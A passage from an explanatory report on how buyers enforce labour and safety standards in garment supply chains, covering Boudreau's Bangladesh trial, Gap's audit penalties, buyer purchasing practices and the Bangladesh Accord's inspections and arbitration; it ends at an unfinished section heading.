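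The trial concerned a 2013 Bangladeshi law that requires every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee. The government's rules are specific. A committee must have between 6 and 12 members, half of them workers. It must meet at least once a quarter, keep written minutes and assess the factory's risks every quarter. When the trial began, all but one of the 84 factories had a committee on paper, but only 15% of the committees had ever done a risk assessment. Many were only a few months old, which partly excuses them. But five months later, the figure was still 15% among factories where the buyers had not intervened.

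The Alliance put 41 of the factories through its enforcement programme and left the other 43 until after the study. It gave four committee members two days of training and had each committee write an action plan. For the next six months it monitored the plan closely, and committees had to send in proof within a few days of each required activity. A factory that repeatedly failed to do so risked suspension, which meant it would lose the business of all 29 buyers. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended 179 factories over its lifetime.

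By the second visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had done a risk assessment. Overall compliance with the law, measured by an index that averages many separate requirements, rose by 0.22 standard deviations. This means a typical requirement improved by about a fifth of the usual spread between factories. An index of safety and safety awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations. Most of that rise came from a checklist of items such as machine guards and protective equipment, which Boudreau's team completed on the factory floor.

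At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, about 15% fewer workers visited the clinic each day, although this result is only suggestive. Factories did not get any faster at making building repairs, which were often expensive. Four or five months later, the gain in compliance had lasted, but the gain in safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant.

Boudreau had planned in advance to compare well-managed and badly managed factories. The comparison split factories at the median by how often managers met with workers to discuss production.

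| Short-run effect of the programme, in standard deviations | Better-managed factories | Badly managed factories | Chance of a gap this large if management made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | 0.36 | 0.08 | 1% |
| Safety | 0.23 | 0.06 | 18% |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | -0.03 | -0.27 | 16% |

The badly managed factories did not measurably improve on compliance or safety, and their workers became less satisfied. Boudreau tentatively suggests that a committee depends on some trust between workers and managers, and that where there isn't any, forcing the factory to hold meetings may just teach workers that management won't listen. Satisfaction had recovered by the final visit, so the drop may have been a temporary reaction to the upheaval.

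Every factory in the trial faced the same legal text, so the wording can't explain why the factories in the programme did better than the others, or why the well-managed ones gained the most. As with Nike's code, clearer wording might still have helped all of them a little, but imprecision was not why factories broke a rule that already specified "once a quarter".

The evidence on management is weaker than the evidence on the programme, because Boudreau randomised which factories got the programme but not how well they were run. In the comparison group, the better-managed factories typically had about twice as many workers as the others. Boudreau found that other known characteristics did not explain the pattern, but the factories may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The study also judges management by a single practice, how often managers meet with workers. Only the gap in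 compliance is large enough to rule out chance with any confidence, and by the final visit it had narrowed so much that chance could explain it too.

The trial also adds to the doubts about audits. At 13 of the factories in the programme, the buyers' records showed that the committee had done a risk assessment by the second visit, but Boudreau's team found that it had not. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and at a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The records were wrong even though the buyers were watching unusually closely and the rule is unusually easy to check.

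### Enforcement and capacity together

In Boudreau's trial, the Alliance mostly added enforcement, so the gains don't show that capacity building worked. The training covered only four people over two days, and Boudreau found no evidence that it caused the gains. The trial suggests that pressure from buyers achieves more in factories that already have decent management. If enforcement and capacity are complements, meaning that each is more useful when the other is present, then threatening a badly run factory is mostly wasted effort and can leave its workers worse off.

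Testing the reverse claim, that help does more good when there is a threat behind it, requires cases where factories got help without a threat. Nike's lean programme added no new threat and seems to have worked on average, but every factory in it was already subject to Nike's audits and could already lose orders. Gap's approach was closer to help alone, since it spent years giving failing factories technical help without penalising them.

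A proper test would assign factories by lottery to management training, close monitoring, both or neither. If training and monitoring are complements, the factories that get both should gain more than the sum of the gains from each alone. Neither Boudreau nor Distelhorst and colleagues could run this test, because the buyers in each case were running only one programme.

The largest study of factories' internal organisation supports the same conclusion, but with weaker methods. Bird, Short and Toffel (2019), in *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices*, used more than 8,000 audits of 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries from 2012 to 2015, all conducted by one firm under one code. Suppliers improved more between audits if they had a certified management system, such as ISO 9001 for quality or ISO 14001 for environmental management. They also improved more if they had a union,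 and less if they paid workers by the piece.

These certificates show that a factory has procedures for finding a problem, assigning someone to fix it and checking that the fix worked, which a corrective action plan also requires. They don't cover wages or hours. The result for piece rates fits the Mexican factories. Workers at Plant B handed in a ticket for each garment they had worked on to get their weekly pay, while Plant A paid its bonuses by team. Bird and colleagues see strong rewards for output as competing with the code. A supervisor whose line is behind has a reason to ignore the hours limit, and workers paid by the piece have a reason to go along.

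*Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices* also finds that certificates and unions are each more strongly linked to improvement where the other is present. A union can tell managers what is wrong, and a certified factory is more likely to have a routine for dealing with it. But these findings are all correlations. An owner who pays for a quality certificate may have fixed the violations anyway, and a union may survive only where managers are already fairly tolerant.

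How buyers monitor suppliers also seems to matter. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Code Contingencies*, found that suppliers improved more when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach and when the auditors were highly trained, and most of all when both were true. This fits the view that a good auditor also passes on know-how. It is harder to reconcile with Boudreau's trial, where the buyers made explicit threats and still got results, though a buyer can both help and threaten a supplier.

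### Does training let buyers avoid paying more?

Capacity building suits buyers because a supplier that learns to work faster delivers goods sooner and with fewer defects, without the buyer having to pay higher prices or extend its deadlines. Calling violations a problem of factory management also draws attention away from the buyer's own purchasing practices. So there is reason to suspect that training is partly a way for buyers to avoid paying more.

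Some of the evidence suggests that building a factory's own capacity improves compliance. Nike's suppliers paid tuition for the lean course and spent eight weeks without the managers they sent. Distelhorst and colleagues describe a major goal of the programme as helping suppliers cope with buyers' demands for smaller orders and faster turnaround. Nike has linked violations to buying habits such as ordering too many styles, forecasting poorly, changing orders late and placing orders too big for the factory. A lean factory copes better with all of these, but Nike could also have changed its orders less often.

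Distelhorst and colleagues summarise research by two campaign groups on the pressure suppliers face. Oxfam studied the supply chains of 20 companies in 15 countries in 2003 and 2004, and concluded that demands for rapid delivery at lower prices were contributing significantly to exploitation. The Clean Clothes Campaign reached a similar conclusion after looking at 30 clothing factories in four Asian countries that supplied big retailers such as Walmart and Tesco. Oxfam said that suppliers without the skills for lean production imitate it by making people work longer for less. One study of a Chinese shoe factory found that lean manufacturing had increased the risks to workers' health and safety.

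This is good evidence that price and deadline pressure causes violations. It doesn't show that buyers offer training instead of better prices, because nobody has compared what buyers pay before and after they start a training programme. The closest evidence comes from Boudreau's trial, which had export prices for 53 of the factories. Prices didn't change, so the buyers got better compliance for the same money. But the programme didn't reduce productivity, wages or employment either, so it may have added little cost. Building repairs were the expensive item, and they didn't speed up.

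The objection is strongest for overtime, because many workers rely on the extra pay. At Plant B, supervisors gave much of the overtime to the Chinese workers the factory had brought in, and the Mexican workers complained because they wanted those hours. Under the Mexican law that Locke and Romis describe, the first nine hours of weekly overtime pay double and the next three pay triple. A 60-hour week therefore earns as much as 75 normal hours, while a 51-hour week earns as much as 54. If a factory became efficient enough to switch to the shorter week but kept the same hourly rate, its workers' weekly pay would fall by 28%. Even with a 25% raise, roughly what Plant A's workers got, they would earn 10% less. Some might gladly accept that in exchange for nine free hours a week, but workers who are barely getting by might not, and either the factory's owner or the buyer would have to pay to close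 the gap.

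## Do buyers reward compliance and punish violations?

Factory managers can judge how seriously a buyer takes its code by whether a bad audit affects their orders, and often it doesn't. Amengual and Distelhorst report that surveys suggest only a small minority of buyers enforce their standards with penalties such as ending the relationship. Their study of Gap, the best available test of whether such penalties work, covers 1,366 factories in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019. Gap gave failing factories extra help throughout but threatened to withdraw its business only from mid-2016, so the researchers could compare the effect of a failing grade with and without the threat.

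### Factories on either side of the pass mark

Comparing factories that failed an audit with factories that passed would be misleading, because the ones that fail are usually worse run. Checking whether failing factories do better at the next audit would also be misleading, because some of them failed partly through bad luck and will probably have better luck next time. Under the scoring that Gap introduced in 2015, 64% of failing factories passed their next audit even before the company made any threats. A Gap manager who saw that figure could easily have concluded that the extra help was working.

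Amengual and Distelhorst used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below a cutoff with cases just above it. If the pass mark is 75, a factory might score 74 instead of 76 because a power cut forced it into overtime or a worker left boxes in front of an exit on the morning of the audit. It is otherwise much like a factory that scored 76, but it gets a red grade and faces the consequences. If factories that barely fail go on to do better than factories that barely pass, the red grade is probably the reason.

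Few factories score exactly at the pass mark, so the researchers used those within about 8 points of it for 2010 to 2014 and within about 13 points for the years after mid-2016. They fitted one line to the failing factories' next scores and another to the passing factories' next scores, then measured the gap between the lines at the pass mark.

This works only if the two groups are alike at the mark. For the period with the threat, the researchers ran about two dozen comparisons, including size, location, past violations and years with Gap. The only significant difference was that Gap re-audited failing factories about two months sooner. Leaving out the quickest repeat audits gave much the same result, though with less certainty.

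### Help alone, then help with a threat

| Period | What Gap did when a factory failed | Effect of failing on the next score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2014 (old scoring) | Extra help | -1.2 points | -4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 (new scoring) | Extra help | -2.2 points | -19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 (new scoring) | Extra help and a threat to end the business | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 |

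From 2010 to 2014, failing an audit had almost no effect on a factory's next score. The estimate rules out a gain of more than about 1.6 points, which is small given a standard deviation of nearly 12. Once the sourcing staff threatened to stop doing business with factories, failing raised the next score by 11.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and the chance of passing by 22 percentage points. Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations*, a university summary, gives this last figure as "22 per cent more likely", which would be a smaller effect. If 64 factories in 100 would have passed anyway, a rise of 22 percentage points brings the number to 86, while a rise of 22% brings it to 78.

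Gap gave an action plan and technical help to factories that passed as well as those that failed, but it gave more to those that failed. The comparison at the pass mark for 2010 to 2014 therefore measures only the effect of the extra help and the bad grade. It can't show whether the help that both groups received worked, so the result doesn't mean that Gap's help was useless.

For the same reason, the 11.6 points may understate the threat's effect. After mid-2016, factories that had just passed also knew that failing next time could put their orders at risk. If some of them improved to avoid failing, the gap between the two groups would be smaller than the full effect of the threat.

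The estimate for 2015 to mid-2016 is too imprecise to settle much, although it should be the most useful of the three because it covers the only period with the new scoring and no threat. It uses just 172 audits, and its interval includes a gain of 11.6 points. It differs from the estimate for the period with the threat by about 14 points, with a margin of error of roughly 19 points. The evidence that the threat made the difference therefore comes mainly from a comparison with 2010 to 2014, when Gap still used its old formula. Measured in standard deviations, the contrast between those years and the period with the threat is too large to attribute to chance, but the new formula could have contributed to it.

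Amengual and Distelhorst also interviewed Gap's managers, who said that the threat was the only major change to the consequences of a failing grade. The result held when they left out factories in Bangladesh, where buyers had set up new safety programmes after Rana Plaza. Amengual and Distelhorst acknowledge that they can't rule out every other change between the two periods.

### Did the factories improve, or just hide more?

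A factory that could lose its biggest customer has more reason both to improve and to cheat. To check Gap's own audits, Amengual and Distelhorst repeated the analysis using only audits by Better Work, the ILO programme, whose inspectors arrive unannounced and generally don't know the details of each buyer's grading formula. Failing made no detectable difference to these scores before the threat, but raised them by 29 points afterwards. That estimate uses only 38 audits, and the true effect could be anywhere from 6 to 53 points. It still eases the concern that Gap's auditors went easier on factories that were about to lose their orders, but some managers may have learned to hide violations from both sets of inspectors.

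Another possibility is that Gap dropped the factories it knew would not improve, leaving only promising ones for a second audit. The researchers found no sign of this near the pass mark. A factory that narrowly failed was about as likely to be audited again as one that narrowly passed, which fits Gap's "two strikes" rule.

Across 130 failing audits after the threat began, the average number of violations fell from 21.6 to 16.3 by the next audit, and the average number of violations of the highest severity fell from 0.8 to 0.2. Some of this improvement would have happened without the threat, since factories that do unusually badly in one audit tend to do better in the next. And a factory that passes with 16 violations is still far from complying with the code.

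### Similar rules, different results

Gap left most of its definitions of violations unchanged from 2010 to 2019, yet the factories showed no detectable improvement in one period and a large improvement in another. If vague or confusing rules had been these factories' main obstacle, the threat should have achieved little, because it didn't make the rules clearer. It may have given some managers a reason to ask what a rule meant, but Gap's compliance staff had been available to explain the rules for years.

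The same goes for capacity, at least near the pass mark. A threat can't give a factory skills it lacks, so the factories that improved must have already had the means to comply or been able to get them once they had a reason to. The second is quite plausible because Gap kept helping. The study therefore shows that adding a threat to Gap's help made a difference, but it can't show that a threat would work alone, because Gap never tried that.

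The result is also weak evidence about the worst factories, because the comparison applies only to those close to the pass mark. A factory 40 points below might feel more pressure, or its managers might decide that passing was impossible and not try. Boudreau's trial in Bangladesh gives some reason to expect the latter, since badly managed factories there gained little from close enforcement.

The threat also appears to have had more effect on factories with more to lose. Among those that had supplied Gap for at least six years, failing under the threat raised the next score by about 26 points. Among newer suppliers the estimate was about 4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the groups is borderline significant. Before the threat, neither group responded to failing, so a long relationship alone did not make help effective. The journal version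 of the study, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), adds that suppliers facing more competition within Gap's supply chain also responded more, presumably because their managers know they are easier to replace.

The threat of losing Gap's orders carries unusual weight because Gap often buys more than a third of a factory's output, and half of its suppliers had been with it for more than six years. The average relationship between a buyer and a supplier in Bangladesh's clothing industry lasts two years, according to research that Amengual and Distelhorst cite. A small brand that buys 3% of a factory's output could adopt the same policy as Gap and get no response from the factory.

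### What a pass mark is good for

Precision is useful here because Gap's threat depended on a defined pass mark. When a factory failed, the computer system automatically notified the sourcing and compliance managers responsible for it, and they told the factory it had to pass the next audit. The sourcing managers, who are rarely experts on ventilation or overtime law, didn't need to judge whether conditions were bad enough to justify a warning.

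If Gap had instead told its sourcing staff to warn any factory with "unsatisfactory conditions", the factory would have argued that its conditions were satisfactory, and a sourcing manager with a shipment due would have been tempted to agree. A score makes the decision to ignore a failure visible to colleagues, though it doesn't prevent it. It also gives the factory a realistic target, which matters because few managers would spend money to satisfy a buyer who might drop them anyway.

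Gap already had a pass mark from 2010 to 2014, when failing led to no measurable improvement, so a clear standard isn't enough to make a threat credible. It may be necessary, but the study had no factories without a pass mark to compare.

Gap's rule about a second chance was informal, and the company ended its relationship with only a little over 40% of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018, according to Rotman Insights Hub. The factories responded to the threat anyway, so a penalty can change behavior without being certain.

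Amengual and Distelhorst suspect that suppliers lose interest in improving once a passing grade removes the threat of punishment. They suggest that Gap may have to keep raising the pass mark. Higher marks would bring further gains only while factories believed they could reach them.

### The case for cooperation

Much of the research before the Gap study favored cooperation with suppliers over threats. Amengual himself had helped make that case in *Virtue out of necessity?*, which recommended that auditors work with factory managers to find the causes of violations instead of threatening to end the contract. Supporters of cooperation argue that suppliers who are threatened hide their problems and may learn only enough to avoid the penalty.

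The largest body of evidence for this view comes from *Code Contingencies*, in which Short and colleagues linked improvement to cooperative monitoring and well-trained auditors. The study's first version, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), used 8,677 audits of 4,940 suppliers in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, all conducted by one auditing company. It measured the proportional change in violations from one audit to the next, so a fall from 12 to 6 counted about the same as a fall from 4 to 2. It measured training by the number of courses the best-trained member of the audit team had taken.

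The study measured cooperation by whether the buyer had announced the audit in advance, and 76% of audits were announced. Auditors and brand managers told Hugill and colleagues that surprise visits convey distrust and that factories sometimes refuse to let the auditors in. On this view, an announced visit shows trust, and the factory may respond by improving.

This is an awkward measure because advance notice gives managers time to hide violations, as auditors in China and Pakistan described. If the factory had notice of the later audit, its improvement will look larger than it was. If it had notice of the earlier one, the improvement will look smaller, because that audit will have recorded too few violations. Buyers also chose whether to announce their audits, and those that did may have treated their suppliers better in other ways.

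Announcing audits doesn't mean having no penalties. A buyer can give notice of every visit, send patient and well-trained auditors, and still drop factories that fail twice. The Gap study tests what happens when a buyer adds or removes a threat, which *Code Contingencies* doesn't do. Threats can also come from outside the buyer, through exposure by journalists and campaigners. *Code Contingencies* finds that suppliers improved more where they ran a greater risk of exposure and where their buyers were more sensitive to it. The first version of the paper measured that risk by press freedom and the number of non-governmental organisations per person.

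The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests. How an auditor behaves during a visit probably affects how much the factory learns, and what the buyer does afterwards affects whether the factory acts on it. The Gap evidence is much stronger on whether extra help is enough without a penalty, because it comes from a nearly random comparison, though it covers only one company. The 2025 version of the Gap study recommends that buyers combine threats with cooperation, as Gap did, and this is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

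### Does better compliance bring more orders?

Buyers could also reward factories that comply. Two studies of whether they do, both with Distelhorst among the authors, reached opposite answers.

Distelhorst and Locke (2018) give a hopeful answer in *Does Compliance Pay?*. They obtained records from a sourcing agent, a company that finds factories for retailers and wholesalers. The records covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012. The agent audited the factories, graded them from A to D and passed the results on to potential customers. In 2012, factories graded A or B received an average of $4.1 million in orders, compared with $2.5 million for the rest. Most of that gap probably has little to do with labour standards, because the compliant factories were also bigger, delivered on time more often and made better goods.

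Distelhorst and Locke compared each factory's orders before and after its compliance grade changed. Becoming compliant was associated with a 4% rise in annual orders (interval 1% to 7%). The link was statistically clear only for clothing, the industry campaigners have targeted most.

Whether the 4% is worth having depends on whether buyers ordered more clothes or paid higher prices. Suppose a factory sells $1 million of clothes a year and keeps 2% of that, or $20,000, as profit. If the buyer orders 4% more clothes at the same price, profit rises by $800, which would barely pay for an audit, let alone for fixing the problems it found. If the buyer pays 4% more for the same clothes, profit triples to $60,000. The agent supplied only the total value of orders, so it is unclear which happened. Most factories seem to have judged the reward too small, since only 28% of the yearly records had a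 compliant grade.

Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin give a discouraging answer in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation: The Missing Middle* (2019). They studied a North American sportswear and equipment brand, which they call Active, that had about 70 factories in its supply chain and a good reputation on labour issues. They matched 1,940 hand-coded violations with 6,403 purchase orders from 2012 to mid-2015.

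Orders from Active did not rise when factories improved, and may have risen when factories got worse. A factory that moved from the better half of the violation counts to the worse half received about $243,000 more in orders the following season, a large difference given that the average factory received roughly $390,000 a season. But the interval runs from $21,000 to $465,000, and the link was not significant in every version of the analysis. The evidence that Active didn't reward improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it rewarded violations.

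One of Active's suppliers had 13 open violations in 2012. It worked with Active's compliance staff for two years and had fixed them all by mid-2014, but that same year it received its smallest seasonal order. Then an audit in October found 12 new violations, including faked records of working hours. Over the next three months, Active ordered $2.3 million of goods from the factory. Most of the goods were not due until the following summer, so Active could have waited. Active eventually dropped the factory for poor quality and late deliveries, just as labour conditions seemed to be improving again.

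At the second factory, violations rose from 17 to 21 while seasonal orders grew from $468,000 to $616,000. When Active asked the factory to keep and disclose records of disciplinary action, its manager replied, "I will not do this." Active ended the relationship in 2014 because of labour violations and moved many of the products to a more compliant factory in Latin America. The old factory had been cutting its prices, while prices at the new one held steady or rose slightly.

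Ten of the 13 factories that Active stopped using during the study came from the half with more violations, so it was willing to punish in extreme cases. It also spent a lot of time persuading and advising factories. It had no response between these and dropping a factory, which is the "missing middle" of the paper's subtitle.

The reasons were mostly organisational. Several departments had to approve each order, and they were in a hurry. Most styles came from a single factory, and another factory could need months of sampling before it could make them. Active was a mid-sized customer that struggled to meet factories' minimum order sizes, so it was hard to split an order to reward a factory. Compliance managers weren't in the meetings where staff divided up the orders, and purchasing staff tended to treat compliance as a pass-or-fail check that someone else had already done.

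### Why the two studies disagree

Buyers' habit of avoiding factories with failing grades and ignoring everything else may explain much of the difference between the studies. Distelhorst and Locke mainly tracked whether a factory moved between a failing grade and a passing one, while Amengual and colleagues tracked whether its number of violations rose or fell. That habit would produce a small reward for compliance in the first study and none in the second.

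The agent's customers could probably also move their orders more easily than Active could. These hundreds of importers chose from a long list of factories with published grades, while Active had few alternatives for any one product. This creates a dilemma for code designers. Stable relationships are supposed to help buyers and suppliers solve problems together, and Gap's long-standing suppliers responded most to its threat. But the more a buyer relies on one factory for a product, the harder it is to move a tenth of the orders elsewhere when working conditions there get worse.

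Either way, the rewards look small next to the penalty Gap introduced. For a factory that sells $3 million of clothes a year to one buyer, a 4% reward for complying is worth $120,000 in extra sales. If failing twice brings a 40% chance of losing the buyer, the expected loss is $1.2 million in sales, ten times as much. These numbers are rough and come from different supply chains, but they help explain why factories reacted to the penalty and mostly ignored the reward.

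Other evidence on rewards is also mixed. Amengual and colleagues cite a survey by Edmund Malesky and Layna Mosley in which Vietnamese exporters were more willing to invest in labour compliance for buyers that paid higher mark-ups. They also cite Indonesian factories that allowed unions, then lost their foreign customers and closed. Managers of clothing factories in Sri Lanka told researchers that importers demanded compliance but offered little in return.

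### How an order can make a violation pay

Besides failing to reward compliance, a buyer can make it unprofitable through its purchasing practices. In an invented example, a factory can sew an order of 20,000 shirts in five 48-hour weeks and asks for $5.00 a shirt. Each shirt costs the factory $3.00 for materials, $1.00 for labour at the normal rate and $0.80 for everything else, which leaves a profit of $4,000 on the order. The buyer bargains the price down to $4.90, and the profit falls to $2,000.

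Then the buyer changes the collar. The factory has to wait a week for the new design, but the delivery date stays the same, so it has four weeks to do five weeks' work. That takes 60 hours a week, which is within the usual limit in a code. But 12 of those hours are overtime, for which the law requires double pay.

| What the manager does | Result for the factory | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays double for overtime and delivers on time | Loses $2,000 | Yes |
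| Pays the normal rate for overtime and delivers on time | Makes $2,000 | No |
| Refuses overtime, delivers a week late and pays a 5% penalty | Loses $2,900 | Yes |

The factory can make money on this order only by underpaying its workers. Neither of the buyer's decisions, to lower the price and to make a late change, was outrageous. With only the lower price, the factory would have made $2,000 legally, and with only the late change, it would have broken even. Together, the two decisions turned a small profit into a loss. The code and the law on overtime pay would be equally clear in every case.

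Humanity United, a foundation that works on forced labour, describes buyers pressing suppliers to deliver quickly and charging them heavy penalties for delays. Amengual and Distelhorst cite Mark Anner's research on a "price squeeze" that leaves suppliers little room to adopt anything that raises costs.

A threat like Gap's affects the manager's decision only if the buyer's business is worth keeping. A manager might accept a $2,000 loss on this order to protect ten profitable ones, but if every order from the buyer is like this one, the manager has little reason to fear losing the buyer. Low prices therefore weaken the penalty as well as causing the violation it is meant to deter. This may partly explain why Gap's older suppliers responded more, since other research suggests that buyers with long-term suppliers tend to pay them better.

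The amounts are often modest. In the example, an extra ten cents per shirt, or 2%, would have let the factory pay its overtime in full and break even. Paying living wages would cost more. Distelhorst and Locke cite a Fair Wear Foundation estimate that living wages would raise the prices importers pay for clothes from China and Vietnam by 2% to 12%.

### What buyers ask of themselves

The Fair Labor Association asks its members to create incentives for responsible suppliers and to show that their orders correlate with factories' labour results. Active would have failed that test despite its good reputation.

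Gap has since added some steps between advice and termination. Its website says it may halt future orders when severe problems remain unresolved. It also charges suppliers for sending work to unapproved factories and spends the money on improving working conditions. Gap says it aimed to place at least 80% of its spending with green-rated factories by 2025 and had reached 68% by the end of 2021. That share would rise if Gap moved orders to better factories or if its existing factories got better grades, so it doesn't show that Gap rewarded any factory.

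Gap Inc. has also cited the Gap study as confirmation that its approach is "an effective model", in a statement where it promises to keep seeking suppliers' views on its purchasing practices. That description is fair for the approach since mid-2016, but the study found no detectable benefit from the extra help Gap gave failing factories in the years before.

Gap's published rules still make the supplier responsible for fixing excessive overtime. The factory must find the cause, adjust its production schedule and improve its management systems. These steps don't cover cases where a late change by Gap caused the overtime. A precise rule for the buyer would be easy to write. For example, a design change less than five weeks before delivery could move the delivery date by the same number of days. Most supplier codes don't commit the buyer to anything like this. Even if they did, a factory would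 have to complain about a broken promise to the customer that decides on its next order.

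## What changes when others besides the buyer can enforce the standard?

Under an ordinary supplier code, only the buyer can act on a violation, and nobody can act against the buyer. A union that learns of a blocked exit can only complain to the brand, and a factory that can't afford a repair at the prices the brand pays has no recourse. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and unions signed in May 2013 after the Rana Plaza collapse, changed this. It is the best counterexample to the view that detailed standards achieve little, because its standards are very detailed and factories have made most of the repairs it required.

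### How the Accord works

The first version of the Accord began with 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history of the programme. Brands and unions renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The current text, the International Accord (2023), is a framework with a separate agreement for each country, so far Bangladesh and Pakistan. The main elements date from 2013. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* lists independent inspections, published reports and a commitment by brands to ensure funds for repairs among the original components.

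Suppose an engineer finds that a column in a six-storey factory is overloaded. The engineer reports to a chief safety officer who is independent of the brands, the unions and the factory, and the committee that runs the Accord may not interfere with the officer's inspections or reports. If the danger is imminent, the officer immediately tells the factory's managers, its safety committee, the brands and the unions. The written report and a repair plan go to the same people and then to the public. Each repair has a deadline, which the officer revises if something outside the factory's control delays the work.

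The brands must then require the factory to make the repairs on time. They must also negotiate prices and terms that make the repairs "financially feasible", or help in another way, such as lending the factory money or paying for the work. If the factory has to close during the repairs, the brands must require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months. A factory that doesn't cooperate gets a notice, then a warning, and eventually loses the business of every brand in the agreement.

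Unions can enforce the brands' commitments. They have as many seats as the brands on the governing committee, which has a neutral chair from the ILO. Either side can appeal the committee's ruling on a dispute to binding arbitration in The Hague, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce the award.

The Accord is much more exact about buildings than about money. An engineer can specify the load a column must bear and the deadline for strengthening it, but the agreement sets no amount that a brand owes a factory that can't afford the work.

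### How much have factories repaired?

By 30 June 2026, engineers had recorded 156,325 hazards at the 1,773 factories in the Bangladesh programme, or about 88 per factory, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council, which now runs the inspections, had verified that 81% of the hazards had been fixed. Factories reported having fixed another 7%, which engineers still had to check. Factories had not reported fixing the remaining 12%, or almost 19,000 hazards.

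This figure is far higher than the 15% fall in violations at Fair Wear factories partly because the two count different things. The Fair Wear figure is a net change, so new violations cancel out old ones that factories have fixed. In Bangladesh, engineers found 95,912 hazards on first inspections and another 60,413 on follow-up visits. Counted the Fair Wear way, open hazards fell from 95,912 to about 29,700, a drop of 69%. That is still a big improvement, but it took up to 13 years, while the Fair Wear audits were about two years apart.

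The remaining repairs are unevenly spread, with the verified share ranging from 52% to 92% in the RMG Sustainability Council's breakdown of fire, electrical and structural hazards. The council's *Safety Remediation Progress* (2023) put progress on hazards found in first inspections at 91% in April 2023, but only 515 of 1,701 inspected factories had finished all of those repairs. The council changed how it calculates progress in January 2026, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't mean that factories have gone backwards.

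The programme can get dangerous boilers repaired or taken out of use. Engineers found critical faults in 641 boilers. By June 2026, the council had verified repairs to 51% of them, and the other 49% were out of use, temporarily or permanently. At the Tazreen factory in 2012, by contrast, auditors had noted safety concerns but production continued until the fatal fire. Less urgent boiler faults have received less attention, and only 13% have been verified as fixed, partly because routine follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025.

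All of these counts come from the programme itself. Its engineers know far more about buildings than a social auditor does, and the inspection reports are public, so the figures deserve more trust than a typical audit score. But they have no comparison group, and some factories would have made repairs anyway after a disaster as large as Rana Plaza. Boudreau's randomised trial tested the enforcement of safety committees in the Alliance, a separate buyer-run programme, so it doesn't fill this gap.

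The Accord also covers only factories that supply its members. In 2025, at least 16 people died in a fire at a clothing factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka where the exits were locked. In a notice reproduced with the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*, the Accord's staff wrote that, to their knowledge, no member brand had listed the site as a supplier.

### Two brands in The Hague

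In 2016 the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI began arbitration against two fashion brands. According to IndustriALL, the cases depended on whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) gives the dates of the unions' two cases against brands. The unions filed the first in July 2016 and the second in October. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear both. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, two months before the planned hearing on whether they had broken the agreement. According to IndustriALL, the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports unions' work on supply chains. The repair money comes to at most about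 $13,000 per factory.

One of the unions' two complaints relied on repair deadlines, which are precise enough that anyone with the inspection report can see whether a factory has missed one. The other relied on the vague phrase "financially feasible." In an ordinary code, a brand would decide for itself what that phrase meant. Here a tribunal would have decided, so the brand couldn't safely choose the cheapest interpretation. An outside judge can therefore make up for some imprecision in a text. But because both brands settled, the tribunal never ruled on how much a brand has to contribute.

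Arbitration was also slow. The first case took 17 months to settle, and in the meantime people may have been working in buildings that needed repairs. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret, which spared them most of the embarrassment. Still, arbitration led to a $2 million payment, and brands rarely have to pay that much for breaking their own supplier codes.

### Which part did the work?

The Accord introduced at the same time engineers, plans with deadlines, public reports, financing duties, a joint penalty and arbitration, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Comparisons with other programmes narrow the possibilities a little.

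Exact safety standards were not enough alone. The Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi was certified under a standard that covered emergency exits, and its workers died behind locked doors. The engineers were probably essential, but their reports were not enough either, because someone still had to make the repairs.

The Alliance had engineers and a joint penalty but no union signatories who could take a brand to arbitration. It too reported that its factories had completed most of their repairs by the time it closed in 2018. This suggests that buyers can get many repairs done without giving unions that power. The evidence is weak, though, because many factories supplied members of both programmes and the Alliance was reporting on its own work.

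Both programmes used a penalty that customers imposed jointly, which gave small customers the kind of influence that Gap had with its suppliers. By July 2015 the Accord had 220 brands, all committed to leaving any factory that refused to make repairs.

The type of hazard probably helped as well. Managers can hide a locked exit on the day of an inspection, but many of the Accord's repairs, such as steel braces on columns, stay in place after the engineers leave. Improvements on overtime and harassment don't last in the same way, so a similar agreement on those subjects would probably achieve less.

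Precision seems to have mattered mainly because it let outsiders act. A union, a journalist or another brand can use a dated repair plan to see when a factory is late, much as Gap's sourcing staff used a pass mark to see when to issue a warning. But without the joint penalty and the unions' right to bring a case, many factories and brands could have missed the same precise deadlines with few consequences.

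An older American system suggests that binding the buyer can also improve pay. *Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains* (Anner, Bair and Blasi, 2012) describes the "jobbers agreements" that a garment workers' union negotiated during the twentieth century with the firms that ordered women's clothing from sewing contractors. The agreements made these firms pay contractors a fair price, limited how freely they could switch contractors, and made them directly liable for some labour costs. Anner and colleagues credit the agreements with dramatically improving wages and conditions. However, the union's members and the firms were in the same country, which is rarely true of clothing brands and sewing workers today.

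### The Accord after its handover

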